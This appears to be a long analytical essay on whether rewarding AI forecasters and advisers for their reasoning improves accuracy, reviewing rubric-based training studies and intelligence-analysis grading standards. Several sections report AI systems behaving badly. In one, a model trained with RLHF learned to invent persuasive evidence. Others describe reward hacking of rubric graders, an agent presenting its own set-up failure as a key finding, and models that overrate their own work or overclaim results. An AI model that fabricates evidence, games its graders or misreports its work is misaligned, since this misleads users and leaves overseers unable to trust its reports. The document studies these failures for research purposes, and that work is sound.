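A rubric for forecasts might score the evidence and also how well the probability follows from it. Real research would raise both scores, while an invented statistic might raise only the first. This works if faking is hard. But if an hour of faking were worth 10 units instead of 3, matching an hour of research would take only 24 minutes. Fluent writing might also raise every score, and then adding criteria wouldn't help. A stricter pass mark might not help either. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the balance between manipulation and improvement depends on how hard each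 is and how well it works. Moving the threshold changes who manipulates and who improves, but not the overall pattern. A grader that opens the cited sources, however, makes faking harder.

Grading reasoning has another possible advantage, which Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) set out mathematically in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. If a grader's score for each stage of the work equals the final reward the model can expect from that point, training on these scores pushes the model in the same direction, on average, as training on outcomes, but with less noise from luck. The rubric they used scored the model on targeted searches, reliable evidence and defensible probabilities, without considering the outcome, and the forecasts improved.

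That condition is very demanding, and the tournament raters, who favored longer rationales, fell far short of it. The case for rewarding reasons is therefore much stronger when the grader can check the work than when the grader mainly responds to the prose.

### Telling persuasion from improvement

Both views predict that ratings will rise during training, so rising ratings can't show which view is right. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) adds that a grader who is too generous by a constant amount can't cause this divergence, because the error raises every score equally.

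Researchers therefore need a second measure that the model isn't trained on. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three stronger models to check answers to medical and scientific questions. In medicine, the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader but rejected by the whole panel rose from 39% to 65% when that grader was weak, and showed no upward trend when it was strong. But a panel of models may share the training grader's biases. Forecasting offers a better check because researchers can wait and compare the forecasts with what happened.

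A fair test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same outcome reward, and add a reward for the rationale's rating to only one of them. If the added reward encourages real work, that copy should forecast new questions more accurately. If its rationales earn higher ratings but its forecasts are no better, it has learned to present its reasons better. If its forecasts are worse, the formula for the joint reward implies that its probabilities should have moved in the direction the grader prefers, and by more when the rating has more weight.

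The test would need a lot of questions. In the earlier example of a 70% event, the difference between the Brier scores of a forecaster who says 70% and one who says 90% has a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the two copies differed that much, detecting an average gap of 0.01 at two standard errors would take

(2 × 0.18 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,300

independent questions. A gap of 0.04 would take only about 80.

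## What happened when models were trained on graded reasoning?

Few researchers have trained models on graded reasoning and then checked whether the answers improved, and their results differ. The best-known warning is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a sample of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. The chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores, because having people rate every answer would cost too much.

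In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, a different small model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests, similar to those human checkers tended to write. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Readers could consult the story and had three minutes per answer, while programming students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

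| Task | Basis of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | People's choices between chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | People's ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

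The accuracy of the answers barely changed in any of the three versions. When the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, readers misjudged 42.9% of the answers before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than random guessing.

The model already invented evidence before training, but readers often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the evidence it invented supported its answer. One fabricated passage gave figures for the economic benefits of free access to research journals, and a reader cited them as a reason for agreeing.

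### What the reward model couldn't see

The experiment had serious flaws, although its result looks like the danger described by the joint reward formula. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from these fragments. Training under those conditions can make a model more convincing but can hardly make it more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

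They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing story explains most of the failure to learn, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose.

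The rerun covered only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study, so it doesn't show how often readers would approve wrong answers from the repaired model. The flaw was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

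Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the restrictions were part of the design, since real graders often have limited information. The original paper never mentioned the restrictions, so this is a poor defence of a claim about standard practice, though it fairly describes many people who grade forecasts. Someone who rates Anna's rationale without looking up her nine tram lines is in much the same position as the reward model, and nobody can look up the answer until July. The 2024 result is therefore decent evidence of what can happen when neither the grader nor the model can find out the answer. Chandna and colleagues lifted both restrictions together, so the rerun doesn't show which one mattered more.

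### A rubric that ignores the outcome

The most direct test on forecasts suggests the opposite. Chai and colleagues first audited 150 trajectories (complete records of an agent's searches and reasoning) from AI agents forecasting 30 live questions on the prediction market Polymarket. The errors, which the researchers checked by hand, included overstated evidence, illogical reasoning and changes in probability without enough support. Yet agents picked the right outcome about as often in trajectories with these errors as in those without them.

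Chai and colleagues' sample was probably too small to detect the effect of reasoning errors on accuracy. Even if the 150 trajectories were independent and half contained errors, the difference in success rate between those with and without errors would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The trajectories are also far from independent, since they cover only 30 questions. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal flawed reasoning, but if these errors made no difference to accuracy, rewarding a model for avoiding them wouldn't improve its forecasts.

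Their rubric has five parts, each worth up to 6 points.

| Part | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, and stopping when more searching adds little |
| Evidence | Using reliable and current sources, and not counting repeated reports as independent |
| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions and considering rival scenarios |
| Probability | Giving a number that follows from the evidence and has a basis such as a past frequency or market price |
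| History | Keeping notes that preserve conflicting evidence and don't distort what the agent found |

The judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, never learned the outcome. Its instructions told it not to make its own forecast and not to reward length or rubric vocabulary. The reward for a stretch of work was

reward = total points / 30, if the judge found no serious violation

reward = −1, otherwise

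Serious violations included inventing facts, distorting notes, forecasting the wrong event or date, and using a leaked outcome. A stretch of work with 24 points would earn 0.8, but if the judge noticed a single invented statistic, it would earn −1 instead.

The penalty can work even if the judge misses most inventions. Suppose honest work would earn U, an undetected invention would add d, and the judge catches a share c of inventions. Inventing pays only if

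(1 − c)(U + d) − c > U

which means that c must be below d / (1 + U + d). If honest work earns 0.7 and an invention adds 0.2, inventing pays only when the judge catches fewer than about 11% of inventions. The judge also read the agent's search results, so it could check whether a quoted figure came from a source, as the reward model in the 2024 experiment could not.

After each line of research, the agent recorded its evidence, current probabilities and reasons for them in a notebook. The software then deleted the search results from the agent's working text, leaving only the question and the notes. This let the judge score each stretch of work separately instead of giving one score to the whole trajectory.

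### Did the forecasts improve?

Chai and colleagues trained Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 4,730 stretches of notebook work, which GLM-5.2 had screened for fabrication but not for whether the forecasts were right. Then it trained on the rubric reward with 680 other questions. They tried two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO compares each attempt's reward with a learned prediction of that reward, while GRPO compares it with the rewards of other attempts at the same question.

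They tested the results on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that issues new questions every two weeks, and on Polymarket-Sim, their own collection of Polymarket questions that resolve within days. The first two columns of figures are Brier scores.

| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket-Sim, 126 questions | Outcomes called correctly, Polymarket-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 | 88 |
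| Rubric with PPO, no notebook | 0.197 | 0.238 | 82 |
| Rubric with GRPO, no notebook | 0.179 | 0.162 | 93 |
| Untrained, notebook | – | 0.193 | 90 |
| Imitation, notebook | 0.192 | 0.162 | 98 |
| Imitation, then rubric with PPO, notebook | 0.151 | 0.147 | 97 |
| Imitation, then rubric with GRPO, notebook | 0.176 | 0.160 | 97 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 | 103 |

With the notebook and PPO, rubric training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench and from 0.162 to 0.147 on Polymarket-Sim. Those were the best scores of any agent tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an open model with more than forty times as many parameters, though the competing models did not have the notebook. On Polymarket-Sim, the trained model predicted one fewer outcome correctly than before training, so its gain there came entirely from better probabilities.

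Chai and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. Another training study offers a rough guide to the uncertainty. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, found on 965 questions that an improvement of 0.013 was statistically significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. This implies that the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.16 to 0.21 per question. They averaged over five forecasts per question, and single forecasts vary more, so 0.25 is a reasonable guess for Chai and colleagues' comparison. The standard errors are then

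ForecastBench: 0.25 / √229 ≈ 0.017

Polymarket-Sim: 0.25 / √126 ≈ 0.022

The gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench is about two and a half standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance if the questions were independent. The gain of 0.015 on Polymarket-Sim is less than one standard error. But questions about similar things, such as the weather in neighbouring cities, tend to have similar outcomes. If that halved the effective number of ForecastBench questions, the gain there would be about 1.8 standard errors. These figures also ignore differences between training runs. PPO was the better of two algorithms with the notebook, and GRPO's gains over imitation were only 0.016 and 0.002.

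The two tests also differ on which stage of the work helped most. On Polymarket-Sim, the notebook and the imitation stage account for 0.059 of the total improvement of 0.074. On ForecastBench, they account for only 0.006 of 0.047, and almost all of the improvement came from the rubric. Chance could easily produce such a difference.

Without the notebook, PPO left the ForecastBench score about the same and made the Polymarket-Sim score worse, but GRPO improved both. Chai and colleagues suggest that scoring each stretch of work gives the model more useful feedback than a single score for the whole trajectory. This may be right, but only the notebook versions had been through the imitation stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of imitation.

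There is little sign that rubric training taught the model to exaggerate its confidence. On Polymarket-Sim, the PPO model was more than 90% confident on 26 questions, a share similar to the untrained model's, and got all 26 right. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would get 26 in a row right about 6% of the time, so the perfect record may be partly luck. But if the model had learned to impress its judge by overstating its confidence, it should have gotten some of these questions wrong.

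### What the experiment didn't measure

Chai and colleagues don't report whether rubric scores rose during training. They also don't report comparing the judge's scores with human scores or testing for gaming. GLM-5.2 both screened the imitation examples and supplied the reward, so a weakness in its judgment could have affected both stages.

The judge had no access to the outcomes, so a model that learned only how to get high grades would have had no obvious reason to forecast more accurately. Better accuracy is therefore some evidence that a model learned more than how to get high grades. A model could still have learned to do both.

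On questions from a third benchmark, FutureX, rubric training made the agents write 14% more with PPO and 24% more with GRPO, though they took roughly the same number of search steps as before (about 15 or 16 per question, multiplying the averages). The extra text could be useful thinking or padding that the judge liked despite its instructions. On the simplest FutureX questions, the PPO model was no more accurate than the model trained only by imitation.

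On ForecastBench, the GRPO model's average confidence also rose from 69.8% to 74.9% between its first and last notebook entries, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. The PPO model's Brier score clearly improved over the same steps, from 0.200 to 0.160, so training with the judge didn't simply make agents more confident without making them more accurate.

The agents could also find market prices by searching, and the rubric allows such prices as a basis for a probability. In one example, the GRPO model gave a 4% chance that someone would say "Leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. Its searches then showed that a central character was half-leprechaun and that the market price was high, and it raised its forecast to 94% and then 95%. Consulting a market makes sense, and the market beat every agent on Polymarket-Sim. But if rubric training mostly taught the model to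 look up the price, its forecasts improved much as Ben's did when he copied the crowd. Chai and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from looking up prices.

They also did not test faithfulness. The notebook gives some reason for optimism, because once the software has deleted the search results, they can influence the forecast only through the agent's notes. But the agent can still draw on what it learned in training, and it may give a note much more weight than its rationale suggests. Researchers could delete one note, rerun the rest of the work and see whether the forecast changes, much as Sarfati and colleagues did with news articles.

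The experiment also had no copy of the model trained on outcomes, so it doesn't show that grading the reasoning works better than waiting for the results and training on those. It does support the claim that a rubric reward can improve forecasts.

### Rewarding only the result

Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about past news events. They rewarded each copy's forecasts using a different proper scoring rule and did not reward its reasoning. They used the other 965 questions for testing.

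| Reward | Brier score | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8), stricter about low probabilities | 0.168 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8), stricter about probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 2,692 |

All five copies improved. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. Much of the gain seems to have come from better calibration, with the average calibration error falling from 0.110 to between 0.043 and 0.095. But given one event that happened and one that didn't, the untrained model gave the first a higher probability 72% of the time, and the trained copies did so only 74% to 75% of the time. A model can improve in this way by adjusting its probabilities while hardly changing its reasons.

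All five rules reward honest probabilities, but the longest responses were about seven times as long as the shortest and had the worst score of the five. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the difference in length could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that an outcome reward only loosely constrains how much a model writes.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers in their story task, without grading its reasoning, the model became more accurate, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and left readers unsure. Rewarding outcomes alone may therefore produce a good forecaster whose rationales are of little use.

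Rewarding only the outcome can also make a model's reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two chatbot answers, list their reasons and pick the better answer. The outcome reward depended only on whether the choice matched a human label. To assess the reasons, they measured how many of the human experts' reasons the model also gave.

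| Training reward | Human reasons recovered | Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.1% | 17.8% |
| Correct choice | 21.1% | 62.0% |
| Correct choice and matching reasons | 37.2% | 0.05% |

Models trained without a reward for their reasons cited less specific evidence and relied more on vague remarks, such as that one answer was more detailed. A model can often pick the preferred answer from superficial signs, without the effort of checking where an answer goes wrong. Models trained with and without that reward did about equally well on the outcome reward during training, so someone watching only that measure would have missed the change.

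The human reasons may themselves be post-hoc justifications, so this study measures agreement with experts rather than faithfulness. The decline in specific evidence still matters to readers, because vague reasons are harder to check.

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for speech recordings. The study trained a model to say which of two synthetic voices better matched a reference recording, and to judge qualities such as emotion and timing. The training rewarded only the verdicts. Human listeners then compared the model's rationales from before and after training, in cases where both versions had chosen the same overall winner. In 11 of 28 judgments, listeners thought the trained model's rationale was better grounded in what they could hear. They favored the earlier model's rationale in one and found no meaningful difference in the other 16. If the two models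 were equally good, a split of 11 to 1 or wider in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time.

That study was small. The reasons may have improved because the model had already learned from examples to cite specific sounds, or because the reward covered several verdicts at once, which may have been harder to guess from superficial signs than a single choice. Nobody has tested either explanation.

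The speech study also found persuasive rationales for wrong verdicts, but these came from a different model, which was trained to imitate a wordier one. Listeners often preferred its longer rationales, mainly when at least one of the detailed verdicts was wrong or when both models picked the wrong winner. The problem came from the model it imitated rather than from training that rewarded verdicts.

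### Rewarding both

The best result in the study by Wang and colleagues came from multiplying the two rewards:

reward = match with human reasons × correct choice

The second term is 1 or 0, so even excellent reasons get no reward if the choice is wrong. Rewarding reasons and choice together, rather than the choice alone, raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a difficult test of judges, from 70.0% to 79.1% for one model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a larger one. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the model made choices that contradicted its own reasons. The joint reward formula allows this separation between text and answer.

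The multiplication is harder to apply to forecasts because one outcome is a noisy guide to whether a probability was sensible. A natural version would multiply the rating by (1 − Brier score). If the rating doesn't depend on the stated probability, an honest probability still gives the best expected reward. But a 70% forecast would keep 51% of its rating if the event didn't happen, so good writing would still get some reward whatever the result.

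### Why the results differ

The experiments by Wen and Chai differ in their models, tasks and graders, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Comparisons within a single study are more helpful. Restoring the story turned a failure to learn into a gain of 23 percentage points, and adding a reward for the right choice stopped a model from contradicting its own reasons.

In the successful cases, the grader could check the reasons against the story, the search results or an expert's own list, rather than judging the prose alone. The model could also improve its answer through honest work. That may be harder in forecasting. A model can earn a rubric's points by finding a company's earnings guidance, but no amount of searching will reveal which way a share price will move over the next two weeks. On such questions, the model may be able to improve only its presentation.

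Chai and colleagues succeeded without any outcome reward, which seems to conflict with the failure Wang and colleagues saw when they rewarded reasons alone. The likely explanation is that the forecasting rubric also graded whether the probability followed from the evidence, so a model would lose points for contradicting itself. This protects against probabilities that don't match the reasoning, but a model can still give a wrong probability that is easy to defend.

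Training also gave the forecasting model little opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It made one pass through 680 questions in batches of five, for a total of 136 updates, and PPO included a small penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model. A much longer run would show whether the gains last.

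## What changes when the product is strategic advice rather than a forecast?

Everyone who forecast the tram line eventually learned whether it had opened by 1 July, but someone who advises a government to sign a treaty may never learn whether the advice was right, because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. People can also disagree about what counts as a good result, and the result may take years to appear. The advice can also change what happens. A warning that a neighbour will cheat may lead to stricter inspections, which stop the neighbour from cheating and make the warning look wrong.

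### A treaty, claim by claim

Suppose Elena advises her government on a treaty that would limit missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases at short notice. She recommends signing it and gives these reasons.

| Elena's claim | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|
| If we sign, the neighbour will ratify within a year (80%) | Yes, if the government signs |
| Inspectors will get into the first base they ask to see within 48 hours (90%) | Yes, if the treaty takes effect |
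| Inspectors would find a hidden launcher within six months (70%) | Only partly, because nobody can count the launchers that stay hidden |
| If we sign, the neighbour will still enlarge its missile force within five years (30%) | Yes, but only if the government signs, and only after five years |
| If we refuse, the neighbour will enlarge its missile force within five years (95%) | Yes, but only if the government refuses, and only after five years |
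| Avoiding an arms race is worth revealing some military secrets | No, because this is a judgment about values |

The recommendation depends mostly on the last three claims, and no outcome can test them all. If an arms race would do harm L and revealing the secrets would do harm S, signing is worthwhile when

(0.95 − 0.30) × L > S

With L at 100, a minister who puts S at 40 should sign and one who puts it at 80 should refuse, even if both accept all of Elena's probabilities. If she is right about everything, there is still a 30% chance that the government signs, the neighbour builds more missiles anyway and her advice looks foolish.

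Scoring only the checkable claims in strategic advice can reward an adviser for recommending the option whose outcome is easiest to predict. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better. An ordinary forecaster can't change that expected score, but an adviser can, by influencing the decision. If Elena is scored on her missile forecast for whichever option the government chooses, she can expect a score of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 if it signs and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if it refuses. An adviser who cared only about her score would therefore recommend refusing, even though she expects an arms race to follow.

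Track records also build up slowly. An adviser who makes one such recommendation a year will have five or six outcomes after a decade, about as many as forecasters in the IARPA tournament received in two months.

Real advice is usually vaguer than Elena's. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. A number would have prevented the misunderstanding, though the failure of the landing couldn't have shown whether 30% was right.

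### How intelligence agencies grade analysis

Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for decades. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests they have used: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds all three imperfect. An agency can apply only the first when an analyst finishes a report.

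After the intelligence failures over 9/11 and Iraq's supposed weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required higher standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set out these standards, now the best known, in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director approved them again in June 2023. ODNI's *ICD 203* makes analysts responsible for excellence, integrity and rigour. Because US analysts traditionally inform policy rather than recommend it, the directive covers only the assessments behind the advice.

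Under the directive's nine criteria, analysts should describe their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. They should also show why the report matters to its reader, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, use visual material where it helps and make accurate judgments. Graders can rate a report as poor, fair, good or excellent on each criterion, but they can't yet know whether a forecast is accurate.

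In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify three assumptions behind the directive: that graders can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

A larger team that included Marcoci tested the first assumption in 2019. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) reports that single raters agreed poorly, but the combined ratings of groups of three had good to excellent reliability. Averaging improved reliability here, as it did for the tournament raters. So even a trained manager who reviews a report alone is giving something close to a personal opinion.

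Three raters can agree and still measure the wrong thing. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, asks whether the scale is valid and whether an overall score makes sense. If a grader simply adds up the criteria, an excellent account of why a report matters can make up for a badly argued conclusion.

IARPA, which ran the forecasting tournament, later set up a programme called CREATE to improve the reasoning in analytic reports through crowdsourcing and structured techniques. Research of this kind can show that a method makes reports more rigorous by the graders' standards, but researchers need real outcomes to show that the conclusions are more often right. Invented cases are convenient for such research but have no real outcomes. Thorburn and colleagues, for example, applied the US scale to fictional reports by professional analysts and members of the public, which scored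 an average of 10.2 out of 24.

### Does meeting the standards predict accuracy?

Manger and van der Weide tested the third assumption with trainee analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces. The trainees used public sources to write 3,000-word reports on real security questions, such as whether a particular event would happen by a deadline. Raters scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven of the nine criteria, for a maximum of 21. The researchers then looked up what had happened and calculated Brier scores. The trainees had expressed probabilities in words, so the researchers converted each word to the midpoint of its official range. For example, "likely" (60–90%) became 75%.

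The rigour scores correlated at −0.36 with the Brier scores, where lower is better, so more rigorous reports tended to contain more accurate forecasts. This correlation is much stronger than the 0.07 between human ratings and the accuracy of single forecasts in the IARPA tournament. With 105 reports, the margin of error puts its size between roughly 0.18 and 0.52, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

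The researchers also compared forecasts that leaned the right way with those that leaned the wrong way, excluding 50–50 forecasts. In a random pair of one right and one wrong forecast, the right one would come from the more rigorous report about 75% of the time. Still, roughly a quarter of the successful predictions came from reports with poor rigour.

Two features of the study may have made the link look stronger than it is. The raters scored old reports and may have remembered how some of the events turned out. Reports from 2021 also had unusually low rigour scores (6.65 on average, compared with 8.2 overall), and 45% of their predictions failed, about twice the usual share. Manger and van der Weide suspect that events in 2021 were harder to predict. If so, one hard year that happened to have low ratings could account for part of the correlation. Comparing reports only with others from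 the same year would help to settle this.

Agreement between raters is also uncertain. The two raters practised on fifteen reports, refined their instructions and agreed well on ten more. They then divided up the remaining reports, so most reports have only one rater's score.

Four of the seven criteria had no detectable relationship with the Brier score: describing sources, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives, and relevance to the reader. The link must therefore come mainly from the other three, which covered uncertainty, argument and the key factors behind an event. The result for alternatives is surprising because top forecasters in the tournament raised more counterpoints. But many trainees handled alternatives poorly, and a modest benefit might not show up in a hundred short reports.

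Analysts who give even odds may often not have worked out what to think, so grading them on caution risks rewarding weak analysis. About a quarter of the trainees' reports gave 50–50 forecasts. Only 28% of those events happened, and the reports scored lower for rigour than the successful ones did.

This study is the best direct evidence that meeting the US standards is associated with accuracy. But it covers only trainees in one country, and it can't show that the standards caused the accuracy, because better analysts may do well on both.

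### How much of an intelligence report can anyone score?

The Dutch researchers had to discard more than half of the reports they found. Of the 199 that had a written text, a stated probability and a deadline in the past, 92 only described a situation, although the course was meant to teach prediction. The researchers also excluded two reports that made conditional predictions, because these didn't forecast a specific event that anyone could check. Strategic advice, including Elena's, consists largely of conditional predictions.

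Professional reports contain more forecasts that researchers can score. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were very well calibrated and very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), collected 3,622 forecasts, but only 2,013 (56%) could be converted into numbers. The converted forecasts were again very good, though underconfident.

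Some of that underconfidence could come from converting the analysts' words into numbers. If analysts write "likely" when they mean 85%, a researcher who records 75% will make them look too cautious. But if the analysts really were underconfident, a grader who marked them down for firm conclusions would make their forecasts worse. Extreme confidence was a bad sign among tournament volunteers, but it may be a much weaker sign of poor accuracy among professionals who already hedge too much.

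These studies show that the forecasts in intelligence reports can be accurate, but not that readers could have identified the best ones from the reasoning. Mandel and Barnes compared the forecast probabilities with outcomes, not with ratings of the reports.

Prose without stated probabilities is even harder to score. The finding that the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than traditional reports depended on readers inferring probabilities from the reports' wording. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that these inferred probabilities were strongly correlated with the readers' own forecasts, so they may partly reflect the readers' opinions. The readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were marginally more accurate than the market's. The evidence that the market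 was better than the reports is therefore weaker than it first seems.

Most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). In those organisations, ratings of the reasoning substitute for results that someone could have collected.

### When a language model writes the advice

Language models can produce a long, orderly case for a recommendation in seconds, but tests of professional work suggest that they are weaker at deciding what matters. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. Models did better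 on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that required judgment.

A mistake by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why this matters for advice. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the write-up could have found the evidence specific and the reasoning clear, because the error was in the experiment's set-up.

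Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the most important findings and tended to stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

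That last weakness would make it risky to let models grade their own advice, and more capable models may not be any fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability didn't reduce a model's preference for its own work and sometimes increased it. Brier scores will eventually show that a model has overrated its own forecasts, but there may never be a similar correction when it overrates its own treaty advice.

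A separate judge doesn't help if it lacks the same skills. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a fake in GPT-5.5's 3D design work. A judge could catch it only by opening the project and inspecting the shapes, so one that can't operate the software would miss it. Similarly, a judge that doesn't know how the neighbour's parliament works can't notice that Elena's rationale overlooks the upper house.

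Models seem to be better at working out how to answer a question than at choosing which question to ask. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. An adviser needs both skills. A model could make an excellent case for the inspection clause without noticing that the government should be negotiating about something other than missiles.

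Overclaiming is easy to expose when results can be measured. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had AI agents try to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, and Owen and Bye warn that AI will claim to have done better. They could check such claims against the measured gains, but a government that takes a model's strategic advice usually has no comparable measurement.

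None of these tests measured strategic advice directly. Like strategic advice, research tasks require judgment about what matters, but they don't involve an opponent who reacts or a dispute over goals.

### Do the reasons determine the recommendation?

Researchers can test whether a model's reasons are faithful even if nobody ever learns whether its advice was good. They could ask a model about Elena's treaty many times, changing one fact, such as whether the neighbour kept its last agreement. Suppose the model recommends signing in both cases. When the neighbour's record is good, it writes that the neighbour can be trusted, and when the record is bad, it writes that this is why inspections are needed. Since the advice stayed the same, the record probably didn't determine it.

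That pattern doesn't prove post-hoc justification, since inspections may be worth having in both cases, for different reasons. A clearer test would change something that shouldn't affect the recommendation, such as which option the prompt lists first or says the minister favours. If the recommendation changes with the minister's preference while the rationale discusses only launchers and inspectors, the rationale has left out a cause. Each version needs many runs, as in the tests that removed articles.

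### What carries over from forecasting

The findings about faithfulness carry over best because many of them came from studies of choices, such as choosing between stockings or rental homes. Slovic's stockbrokers rated companies as investments, which is close to giving advice, and the hint tests on language models used multiple-choice answers rather than probabilities. But most of these choices were small and quick, and none involved weeks of debate in a ministry.

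Experiments have also found direct evidence that models can talk people into wrong answers, and recipients of strategic advice rarely get the feedback that made students sceptical. However, the questions in those experiments had correct answers, so the results don't show whether a model can also change what people want from a treaty.

The evidence on how ratings relate to accuracy applies only to the forecasts inside a report, mainly through the Dutch study. We can infer only by analogy that convincing reasons may also accompany bad recommendations. Graders might judge recommendations better than forecasts, because they can check from the report alone whether the conclusion follows from the stated probabilities and values. They might also judge them worse, because they can't learn from outcomes which features of a rationale to trust. Karvetski and colleagues' composite score depended on that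 kind of learning.

The advantage of judging forecasters on results also applies to strategic advice only by analogy, and the analogy is poor for slow decisions. Tournament forecasters could learn from frequent results, but Elena may wait five years for one. It may be better to judge her on her process, even though that approach has a mixed record in laboratories and did poorly in the tournament.

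Training a model to give strategic advice raises the same problem. Chai and colleagues rewarded a model's reasoning without using outcomes, but they could then check its forecasts against what happened. A developer who used this method for strategic advice could see the rubric scores rise, but could check those scores only against the accuracy of the forecasts in the advice.

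## Which ways of grading keep reasons tied to accuracy?

A grader who only reads a rationale mostly learns how well it is written. Other methods check for results that good writing alone can't produce, such as an improvement in the reader's Brier score or sensible answers to related questions. All these methods have weaknesses, and researchers have tried only some of them on forecasts.

### Rewarding an improvement in the reader's forecast

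One method ignores the text and scores the person who reads it. The reader states a probability, reads the rationale and states a new probability. Once the outcome is known, the writer receives

reward = reader's Brier score before − reader's Brier score after

Suppose the reader starts at 50% and the true chance is 70%.

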